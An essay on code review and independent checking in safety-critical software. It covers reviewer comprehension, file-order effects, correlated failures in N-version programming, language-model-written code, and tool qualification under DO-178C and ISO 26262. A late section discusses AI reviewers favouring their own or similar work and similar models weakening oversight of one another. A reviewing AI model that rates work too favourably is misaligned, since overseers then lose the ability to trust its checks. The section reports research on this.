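Suppose a change lowers a threshold in an engine controller from 800 to 700 rpm. A reviewer who sees only the new number can check little more than whether the comparison still points the right way. If the reviewer also knows that the change is meant to let a warm engine idle, they can ask whether anything else in the controller reacts badly to 750 rpm.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, found that the main difficulty for reviewers at Microsoft was understanding the change. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, classified 570 comments from 200 review discussions, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. One senior developer said the hardest part was "understanding the reason of the change". The surveyed programmers also rated finding defects as the goal that required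 the most understanding, well ahead of improving code style or readability.

Finding defects was the main reason to review code for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the review comments were about defects. Most of those concerned small logical mistakes, such as a case the author had not considered. Another 29% of the comments suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Some interviewees admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in code they didn't know. A senior developer had seen colleagues comment on formatting while missing security problems.

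The 14% is not a detection rate, because nobody knew how many defects the changes contained. Careful programmers may have left few to find, but the interviews support Bacchelli and Bird's explanation that reviewers often understood the changes too poorly to find more.

Reviewers tried to understand unfamiliar code by reading the author's description, running the code or sending emails. Between 20 and 40% of the time, they talked to the author in person, at the risk of picking up the author's mistakes.

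### Defects spread over several files

The conflict between `check_speed` and the monitor is a delocalised defect, one that a reader can recognise only by combining information from different parts of the program. The missing NaN test was another, because a reader could see its danger only by looking at the sensor software and the fuel control.

Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, found that many of the defects inspectors struggled to find were delocalised. They had 47 computer science students inspect Java code containing 20 known defects, without a prescribed method. Eight of the defects were each found by half of the inspectors or fewer, and six of those eight were delocalised, compared with three of the other twelve. Two of the delocalised defects were found by nobody.

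The comparison used only twenty defects, which also differed in other ways, so it does not prove that delocalisation made some of them harder to find. However, the same researchers repeated it with 64 students and equal numbers of local and delocalised defects, and the delocalised ones were again harder to find.

Object-oriented languages such as Java make the problem worse because they encourage programmers to split a program into many small routines that call or inherit from one another. A single line may use three routines defined in three other files. Reviewers lose their place if they follow every call, and if they skip some, they have to guess from the names what those calls do.

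### Large changes and limited memory

Working memory, the short-term store people use while thinking, holds only a few items at once. A reviewer comparing a call in one file with a definition in another has to remember the call while looking for the definition. The more code there is between the two, the more likely the reviewer is to forget a detail.

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, tested this with 50 developers, 46 of them professionals. Each reviewed one small change and two large ones to a text editor that few were likely to know. The small change showed 31 lines of new code and contained three defects. One large change showed 490 lines and contained nine defects, and the other showed 233 lines and contained ten.

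To make the reviews comparable, the researchers put the same kind of mistake in both small and large changes, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the engine controller, this might be `set_limits(6000, 700)` where the definition expects the lower limit first. The call looks reasonable until the reader checks the definition. Reviews of the small change were significantly more effective. Everyone reviewed the small change first, so they may also have been fresher for it, though they were less used to the program and the review tool.

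Forty-five of the participants also took a memory test that involved remembering letters while doing arithmetic. Those with a larger working memory were moderately better at finding delocalised defects, but test scores were almost unrelated to how well participants found other kinds. Baum and colleagues regard this as good news for teams, since people with average memories can still review most code well.

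Records from real projects also show that reviewers pay less attention to each file as changes grow. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that other people review before it joins the shared code. Each extra file in a pull request reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 9%. At that rate, a file's odds of receiving a comment are roughly half as high in a ten-file change as in a three-file change.

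In the same data, the smallest changes were not the safest. In pull requests of two or three files, more than 60% of the files needed a bug fix the next time someone changed them, compared with 35% in pull requests of ten files and more than 59% in the largest pull requests. The researchers suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. The engine example has this problem because the change is tiny.

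However, Rahman and colleagues used a crude measure. They counted a file as having hidden a bug if the next pull request to touch it changed it in a commit with a word such as "fix" or "error" in the message. By this count, 57% of all the files had hidden bugs. A later fix may have nothing to do with the earlier change, and some files need frequent repairs however well people review them. The controlled experiment is therefore better evidence about size, even though it was much smaller.

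### The order of the files

Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and many people start at the top. In slides that Bacchelli (2022) presented, reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one in the list. If reviewers' attention fades or they can't keep any more code in mind, they will review the files whose names sort last less thoroughly.

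In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) began by studying 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files listed near the end of a pull request received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test.

They then ran an experiment in which 106 people reviewed five short files. One file used `>` where it needed `>=`, which denied some customers a discount. Another was missing a `break`, the statement that ends one branch of a Java `switch`, so the program charged British customers twice the correct shipping cost. One group saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the other group saw these two files swapped.

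| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 people (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 people (52%) | 24 of 56 people (43%) |

A file's position clearly affected whether participants found the wrong comparison, but the difference for the missing `break` was small enough to be chance (p = 0.35). On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them thought position had made no difference to whether they found the defects.

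The best-known figure from this experiment is that people had 64% lower odds of finding the wrong comparison when its file came last. The share who found it fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of about two-fifths. The odds fell further because they are the number of people who found it divided by the number who did not. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) incorrectly repeats the figure as "64% less likely" and applies it to defects in general, without mentioning the null result for the missing `break`.

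In their own survey of 1,355 developers, only 10% considered alphabetical file order the best, 58% said it made them switch context more often, and 64% either worried that it made them miss bugs or were unsure whether it did. These answers show that developers dislike the order, but Fregnan's participants were poor judges of how it affected their own work.

In the large set of project records, the effect was tiny. The share of files that soon needed a bug fix rose from 56.7% for the first file in a pull request to 61.5% for the thirtieth. Buggy files were on average only 0.044 standard deviations further down the list than the others. Some of even this small difference could be due to the size of the pull request, because only a large one has a thirtieth file. Comments are also a poor measure of review quality. In these records, files that later needed a fix had been slightly more likely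 to receive comments, perhaps because difficult code tends to have more bugs and prompt more comments.

### Comments by earlier reviewers

People tend to look for whatever comes to mind most easily, such as a kind of problem they have seen recently. If a colleague has commented that a function fails to handle NaN, the next reviewer might search the rest of the change for NaN problems and overlook a wrong limit. Psychologists call this effect "priming".

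In 2020, Spadini and colleagues showed reviewers a comment that pointed out a bug. According to the summary by Fregnan and colleagues, Spadini's team expected the comment to make reviewers miss other kinds of defect, but it did not. When the bug was of a kind that developers rarely look for, the comment was a useful reminder.

This is reassuring for teams whose reviewers can see one another's comments, but the experiment used comments that reported a bug. A comment such as "I've checked the limits and they're fine" could have a different effect, since it gives the next reader a reason to skip that part.

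### Code that is missing

A reviewer has to expect a line to notice that it is missing, and that expectation must come from the requirement, similar code or knowledge of the rest of the system. Fagan's inspections at Aetna showed that omissions are also common.

The experimental evidence is limited. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood had 69 students search for 14 defects using three reading techniques, and noticed that the three defects involving omissions seemed hard to find with all of the techniques. This observation did not come from a planned comparison.

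In Fregnan's experiment, however, 50 of the 106 participants found the missing `break`, almost as many as the 52 who found the wrong comparison. The omission probably stood out because the branches above it all ended with `break`. `check_speed` has no similar pattern to show that a test for NaN is missing. Reviewers may therefore be fairly good at noticing gaps in a pattern and much worse at noticing that an entire case is absent. To test this, researchers would need to plant the same mistake in both forms, which none of these experiments did.

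Review tools make a missing change particularly hard to notice because they display the lines that changed, with a few lines of context around them. In the engine example, the defect is that the programmer did not change the monitor, so the monitor's file is not in the list of changed files, and a reviewer could read every displayed line correctly and still miss the defect.

### Insiders and outsiders

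Someone who maintains the monitor would probably see the problem with the new limit at once. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback. They said that feedback from these reviewers was deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects or a better design, while reviewers new to the files commented more on names and style. These are opinions, partly from people describing their own strengths, but they match the interviewees' accounts of looking only for obvious bugs in code they did not know.

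Reviewers may miss defects in unfamiliar code partly because it takes up more of their working memory. People can combine several facts into a single familiar unit, which takes up less working memory than the separate facts. A maintainer may remember the limit in `check_speed`, the limit in the monitor and the emergency mode together as "the low-speed protection", while to a newcomer they are three separate facts in separate files.

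Knowing a particular system is different from being an experienced programmer. Everyone in Fregnan's experiment was new to the code, and neither their years of professional software development nor their experience with Java or code review predicted whether they would find either defect. People who had reviewed code more often in the previous three months were less likely to find the missing `break`. This may be a coincidence, because the researchers tested eight factors for each defect, and one could easily appear significant by chance.

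Outsiders have a different advantage, because they have to ask about things the team takes for granted. At Microsoft, questions and answers about the meaning of a change were the second most common type of review comment. Many such questions only help the reviewer catch up, but the team can also discover from a question such as "Why 700?" that it never agreed on the lowest safe idling speed.

None of the experiments described above had insiders and outsiders review the same code. The evidence as a whole suggests that insiders are better at finding subtle defects and conflicts between components, while outsiders can find local slips and are more likely to question a requirement that the team has misunderstood. The Goddard trial fits this pattern, since its independent team seemed to help with requirements but not with design errors that involved more than one component.

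Safety standards address a reviewer's independence but not their knowledge of the surrounding code. A checker can satisfy DO-178C's independence rule without knowing that the monitor exists. For an important change, it makes sense to have one reviewer who knows the surrounding code and another who had no part in it.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Smaller changes have the best support, from Baum's experiment. Splitting a change that mixes unrelated tasks also seems to help. Baum and colleagues cite two user studies from 2015. One found that splitting improved reviewers' understanding, and the other also reported positive results. But better understanding does not guarantee that reviewers find more defects. Splitting can also go too far if each reviewer sees one harmless piece and nobody sees how the pieces fit together.

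Eye-tracking research suggests another reason to keep changes short. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* summarises experiments from 2006 and 2012 in which people who spent longer scanning the whole code before studying individual lines found defects faster. Scanning 30 lines first is easy, but few reviewers will scan 500. The experiments do not show that telling reviewers to scan first would help, because the people who scanned longer may already have been better reviewers.

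Showing files in a better order may help reviewers, but this is unproven. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, proposed replacing alphabetical order with one that helps the reader understand the change, mainly by keeping related parts together and providing information before the reader needs it. In the experiment with 50 developers, results favoured good orders over bad ones but were not statistically significant. They had recruited fewer people than their calculations required, so they may have missed a real benefit. Two-thirds of the developers in the 2026 survey wanted tools that could group related files or let them choose the order. Until someone shows that reordering works, code authors can follow Fregnan's simpler suggestion and tell reviewers which file to read first.

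Checklists have done fairly well. The experiment with 69 students divided them into three equal groups:

| Technique | Average defects found, out of 14 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a checklist | 7.3 | 72 minutes |
| Writing a specification from the code | 6.2 | 77 minutes |
| Following typical uses of the program through the code | 5.7 | 82 minutes |

The difference in defects found was not statistically significant, and the experiment had no comparison group that read without a technique. The students who wrote specifications appeared to do best on the delocalised defects, so a checklist may be quicker but not the best choice for every kind of mistake. In the earlier experiment with 64 students, those who wrote specifications did not find significantly more defects per person than those who read unguided. But as a group they found every defect, while the unguided readers as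 a group missed some. This difference matters if several people review the same code.

The research magazine Horizons reports a more recent study of checklists by Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves of the University of Zurich, involving 70 people. The study concluded that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient by reducing the load on working memory. However, greater efficiency is not enough for safety review, because a reviewer can find more defects per hour and still miss a dangerous one.

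Some evidence also supports prompting reviewers to look for a particular kind of defect. The comments in Spadini's experiment worked as prompts, and they helped reviewers find neglected kinds of bug without making them worse at finding others. This suggests that a team should choose prompts for the mistakes its reviewers usually forget to look for, rather than those they already check. For the engine controller, a good prompt might be "Search for every other place that uses the old limit".

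No one yet knows whether other remedies catch more defects. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) built prototypes to counter decision fatigue and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one's first impression was right. Reviewers who tried them accepted some of the techniques well, but the researchers tested mainly usability. Rahman and colleagues want tools to show which files a reviewer has opened and which have received no attention. This might help with files at the end of a long list, but it would not help with the monitor, because the monitor is not on the list.

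## When author and reviewer make the same mistake

A team that worries about missed defects can add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 18% of defects, about 3% will get past both, but only if the defects that the first reviewer missed are no harder than average for the second. In `check_speed`, a reviewer who overlooks the wrong limit may have been tired, and the next reader will probably catch it. But a reviewer who overlooks the missing test for NaN has probably not thought about broken cables, and the next reader may not either.

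The same problem arises between an author and a single reviewer. Authors correct the mistakes they notice, so most of the mistakes left for the reviewer are ones the author tends to overlook. A reviewer who thinks like the author will overlook many of them too.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a voter accepts the majority result. Some systems instead ran two versions and compared their results. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control system disconnected if its two programs kept disagreeing. A Swedish railway installation set its signals to red when its versions disagreed. Neither voting nor comparison protects against a mistake that versions share, because two wrong programs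 can agree with each other or outvote a correct one.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar echoes whether an imaginary missile defence system should launch an interceptor. The decision depended on 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size.

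The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases, which were different for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Finally, the researchers ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

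Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so writing the programs in different places did not prevent them.

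One condition required checking whether three points lay on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results with the limited precision the programs had to use. Although four programmers made this same mistake, it caused coincident failures on only eight inputs.

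About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that compilers and tests remove individual slips and leave common misconceptions behind. If the second explanation is right, an unusually large share of the mistakes left in code that has passed its tests will be ones that reviewers might have made themselves.

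### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics blamed a casual development process and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published rates. They conceded that one of those experiments may have used harder inputs. After the students had done their own testing, their programs had to pass the 200 random cases to enter the experiment.

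Another objection was that a six-page specification and a program of a few hundred lines left little room for different designs. UCLA's main experiment had used a 64-page specification and programs of more than 1,200 lines, though the programs in both experiments were tiny by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the designs more alike.

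The critics also said their own results were different, because they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. But a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that UCLA had tested this statistically. Different faults can also make programs fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson had seen with faults in unrelated parts of their programs. A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

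The reply gives only one side of the argument, but it is convincing on the statistics. It doesn't show how professionals would have done, because all these experiments used students. The only relevant detail is an anecdote about a participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program had failures that coincided with those of a program written by a student with no professional experience.

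Majority voting removed most failures in Knight and Leveson's data, and they never claimed that N-version programming was useless. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while three programs with a majority vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

Whether programs fail independently is critical for systems that must almost never fail. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours, but confirming that by observation would take over a million years of running time. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for such systems and that the other arguments for it are too weak.

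### The mathematics of two checks

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs written separately tend to fail on the same inputs. They consider a large population of programmers and the share who would write a program that fails on a given input. That share is higher for difficult inputs than for easy ones, so programs by two people who never meet are both more likely to fail on the difficult inputs. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

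*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods and may find different inputs difficult. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same mathematics to checks on a single program, with defects in place of inputs.

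Let *a* be the probability that the first check misses a particular defect, and *b* the probability that the second check misses it. If neither check influences the other, the probability that both miss this defect is *a* × *b*. Averaging over all defects gives:

```
P(both miss) = mean(a) × mean(b) + covariance(a, b)
```

The covariance measures whether *a* and *b* tend to be high for the same defects. It is positive if the same defects are hard for both checks, and negative if each check tends to find what the other misses. For two checks of the same kind, it equals the variance of *a*, which is never negative, so two such checks can never do better than multiplication predicts. They do worse whenever some defects are harder to find than others.

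Suppose a program has 1,000 defects, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. The first reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones, which leaves 90 of each and makes an overall miss rate of 18%. The result of adding a second reviewer depends on which defects that reviewer misses:

| Second reviewer | Easy defects missed | Hard defects missed | Overall miss rate | Both miss, by multiplication | Both actually miss |
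|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 10% | 90% | 18% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Generalist | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Specialist in hard defects | 30% | 10% | 28% | 5.0% | 3.6% |

A second reviewer like the first finds 81 of the 90 remaining easy defects but only nine of the 90 remaining hard ones, so 90 defects remain undetected. The generalist finds slightly fewer defects alone, but as second reviewer finds 80% of each kind and leaves only 36 undetected. The specialist finds far fewer alone and also leaves 36 as second reviewer.

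Adding more reviewers of the first kind helps very little. A third would reduce the 90 remaining defects to 74, and a team would need ten such reviewers in total to leave fewer defects than the first reviewer and the generalist leave together.

Teams rarely know these rates, but whatever they are, a mixed pair never misses more than the average of the two matched pairs. This is because (*a* − *b*)² cannot be negative, so *a* × *b* is never more than the average of *a*² and *b*². Here, two reviewers of the first kind miss 9% and two generalists miss 4%, an average of 6.5%, while one of each misses 3.6%. A mixed pair can still miss more than the better matched pair if one kind of check is much stronger than the other.

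### Reading and testing railway software

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students searched for faults by checking the code, and 36 did so by testing it. The two programs contained 16 faults that engineers had made in real signalling work, and either method could reveal all of them. From the share of students who missed each fault, the researchers calculated how pairs of checks would perform:

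| Pair of checks | Faults missed by both | Prediction by multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checks | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two rounds of testing | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Combining a code check with a test worked better than two code checks because the methods had different weaknesses. Four faults involved the labels that describe a train's route through a section of track. Code checkers missed these 70% of the time and testers 29%. For the other 12 faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. Overall, code checking missed 42.6% of the faults and testing missed 48.3%, so a manager who looked only at these totals might have chosen two code checks.

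The covariance was negative for one program and slightly positive for the other, but the mixed pair was the best choice for both. The researchers did not observe actual pairs at work, and their calculation assumes that one check does not influence the other. A tester who knew that a colleague had already approved the code might search less carefully.

### Shared errors in code written by language models

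Language models have made it easy to produce separate versions of a program, and researchers have used them to repeat the 1986 experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running programs. The researchers combined 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

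In the million-input test, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, when only 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these failures seem to come from a single misconception. Two conditions require the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is very large, while the diameter of the smallest enclosing circle is just the distance between the outer two points.

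Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. They found an ambiguity about angles, but the circle mistake is one of geometry, and clearer wording might not have prevented it. The specification has also been public since 1986, so the models may have learned from the same discussions or solutions.

Voting by three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures and which any two others could outvote. The remaining 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting was good at removing one program's unusual mistake but did much less about the mistake that many programs shared.

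Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve mostly smaller or older models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three programs from a mixture of models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made very little difference, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions. The programs failed together most often on inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed, such as the largest permitted value.

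Shared errors also occur outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. The effect of accuracy may have a partly benign explanation, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth and more accurate models may choose those more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) treats similarity between models as a weakness when one judges another's work.

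It is unclear whether stronger models also share more errors in code. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had less overlap with other models in the inputs they failed on than the weaker ones did. They explain that stronger models avoid the simple mistakes that weak models have in common. They measured whether models failed the same test, while the multiple-choice research measured whether models gave identical wrong answers, so the two results could both be true. Neither gives a reliable error correlation for the strongest models now in use.

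### Choosing a different kind of reviewer

The coding experiments measured shared errors in writing programs, so they don't show how well people or models review AI-written code. They do offer some guidance on which reviewers are likely to make different mistakes from the author. They are most relevant to a reviewer who works out the expected results before reading the code, because that task is much like writing another version of the program.

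The simplest option is to ask the same model again in a fresh context, without the conversation in which it wrote the code. The new request then leaves out any mistaken statement the model made earlier, such as that "reject" means "replace with the nearest limit". But the model still has the same tendencies, so in the formula this counts as a second check of the same kind. The programs that Nogueira and colleagues took from one model were separate samples, and voting among them achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

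A reviewing model may also show self-preference, rating work too favourably because the work is its own or resembles its own. A fresh context may not remove this bias, since the code still has the same style. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, argue that the model that wrote a piece of code is poorly placed to decide whether the code needs checking. They cite 2024 research in which models gained little from repairing their own code because they were poor at judging it. They also cite a 2026 study in which the way someone described a change systematically swayed automated reviewers. This is a good reason to give the reviewer the requirement and the code but withhold the author's explanation, at least at first.

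A model from another developer should help more, but the improvement may be modest. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent system, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems. The choice of system mattered more than these averages indicate, because OpenAI's Codex produced 11 programs that passed the entry tests and none of them failed afterwards. Any of them would have exposed the circle mistake in another system's program, but nobody could have known beforehand which system to choose.

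Another method of checking can differ much more from the author. Static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it, may find every instance of one kind of defect and none of another. In the example with 1,000 defects, suppose a tool finds all the hard ones and none of the easy ones. It misses 90% of defects overall, but adding it to the first reviewer leaves 90 defects undetected, as many as adding a second copy of that reviewer would.

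The advantage depends on where the tool's criteria come from. Zinovyeva and colleagues built an assistant for writing car software, with a separate tool that searches code for patterns that break a set of rules. In a two-week trial, nine developers used this tool more than any other part of the assistant. However, the model also received the same rules when it wrote the code. Its C functions broke fewer of them than the engineers' own production code did. The researchers attribute this to what the rules reward, not to better code. Both the model and the tool could miss a dangerous mistake that no rule covers.

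Tests have the same weakness if the model that wrote the code also writes them, which is why DO-178C separates coder from tester at its stricter levels. Knight and Leveson cite a 1988 study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures. They suggest that people who write test data may make the same mistakes as programmers. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it shows only that the code matches a formal statement of the requirement. If a model misreads "reject" and repeats the mistake in both the code and the formal statement, the proof will still succeed.

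A team can measure how much its checks overlap by planting known defects in a program, running each check separately and recording which defects each one misses. Totals are not enough, because they don't show whether the checks miss the same defects. Grouping the defects into broad classes gives a rougher estimate. When Littlewood and colleagues grouped the railway faults this way, the estimated chance of missing a fault hardly changed for one code check combined with one round of testing, but it fell from 24.4% to 20.7% for two code checks. The estimate for two code checks was too low because the class averages hid differences in how hard the faults within each class were to find.

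## Code written by conventional tools: trust the tool or check its output

Safety engineers relied on code that no person had written long before language models existed. A code generator uses fixed rules to turn a design model, such as a diagram of connected blocks, into source code. A mistake in the generator, or in the compiler that translates its code, can put the same fault into every program the tool processes.

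Industry deals with this risk in two ways. A team can qualify the tool by gathering enough evidence to justify checking its output less, or leave the tool unqualified and check its output as thoroughly as if a person had written it. Qualification takes a lot of work at the start, whereas a team must recheck the output of an unqualified tool every time the code changes.

### One function, two routes

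Suppose the engine controller's programmers stop writing `check_speed` by hand and draw it as a model. The model accepts a speed that is at least 800 and at most 6,000, and rejects anything else. (Another part of the model reports sensor faults.) NaN, the value that stands for a broken cable, fails both comparisons, so the model correctly rejects it. The generator then produces this code, in which `!` means "not" and `&&` means "and":

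```
if (!(speed < 800) && !(speed > 6000))  return speed;
return REJECTED;
```

Whoever built the generator assumed that "at least 800" and "not below 800" are equivalent. That is true for every ordinary number but not for NaN, which is neither below 800 nor above 6,000, so the code returns NaN as a valid speed.

If the generator is unqualified, DO-178C requires these two lines to be verified like any others. People or qualified checking tools have to compare them with the model, and someone has to test the compiled function against the model. A test with NaN would expose the mistake.

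If the generator is qualified, perhaps nobody will read the two lines, so testers have to find the mistake when they test the generator itself. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015), a paper by a consultant on airborne software, explains that qualification can also replace some of the project's own tests. The testers sort possible input models into classes that the generator should treat alike, and run it on representatives of each class. They also have to verify their test procedures and results, and show that the tests cover the requirements in those representative models.

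For Level A or B software, the remaining work is roughly as follows:

| Check | Qualified generator | Unqualified generator |
|---|---|---|
| Model against the higher-level requirements | Remains | Remains |
| Source code against the model and the architecture | Qualification can replace it | Remains |
| Source code against coding standards | Qualification can replace it for the rules it covers | Remains |
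| Execution time and memory use on the real processor | Remains | Remains |
| Tests of the compiled code against the model | Qualification can reduce them if it included equivalent tests | Remain in full |
| Tests of the compiled code against the higher-level requirements | Remain | Remain |

The model needs the same review on both routes, because even a perfect generator will reproduce a wrong limit.

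### How aviation grades tools

DO-178C sorts tools by what an error in the tool could do to the software on the aircraft:

- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
- **Criterion 2:** The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other activity. An example is a proof tool whose results replace certain tests.
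- **Criterion 3:** The tool could miss an error, but the applicant uses its results only for the check it automates. A tool that measures test coverage normally belongs here.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
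| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion standard, DO-330, sets the objectives for each level. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the reasoning behind both DO-330 and DO-178C. At TQL-5, the applicant writes down what the tool has to do for the project (the tool operational requirements), installs the tool and shows that it meets them. At this level, nobody outside the tool's developer needs to see how the tool works.

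At TQL-4, the operational requirements also have to be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent. The tool's developers derive more detailed requirements from them and show that their tests cover the detailed ones. TQL-3 adds coding standards, low-level requirements and tests that run every statement in the tool. At TQL-1, the tests have to meet the same coverage measure as Level A flight software, and 11 objectives that also apply at TQL-2 have to be met with independence. A tool that generates Level A code therefore goes through much the same process as hand-written Level A code.

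One of these objectives requires a check that the installed tool meets its operational requirements, and tool developers were unsure what independence meant for it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) says that at TQL-1 and TQL-2, the people who developed the tool should not also write the test cases for this check. The forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish DO-178C, and its papers are not official guidance.

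The forum's answer resembles DO-178C's rule that the coder should not write the low-level tests. It would help catch the generator's mistake if the new tester thought of NaN. But the forum does not ask for the tester and the author of the operational requirements to be different people. If one person does both jobs and forgets NaN, it will be missing from both the requirements and the tests.

When a qualified tool or its operating environment changes, the FAA expects the applicant to analyze what the change affects. The previous standard, DO-178B, classified tools as either development tools or verification tools. A tool qualified as a verification tool under DO-178B must be requalified if it now needs TQL-4 because its results replace other checks on Level A or B software.

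### How other industries grade tools

ISO 26262, the standard for cars, starts with two judgements about how a project uses the tool. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related item nor let one go undetected, and TI2 if it could. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that it would prevent or detect the malfunction, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for anything less. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

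| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard lists four qualification methods: relying on experience from earlier use, evaluating how the developer built the tool, validating the tool, or developing it to a safety standard. For TCL3 tools used on the most critical software, ASIL C and D, it recommends the last two more strongly.

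A generator's grade depends partly on whether the team checks its output. The generator is at TCL1 if thorough reviews and tests would catch nearly any mistake it makes, but the same generator would be at TCL3 if its code went into the car unchecked. A team can justify claiming TD1 only if it knows how well its checks work. Having a colleague read the code is weak support for that claim unless the colleague would probably notice that `!(speed < 800)` is true when `speed` is NaN.

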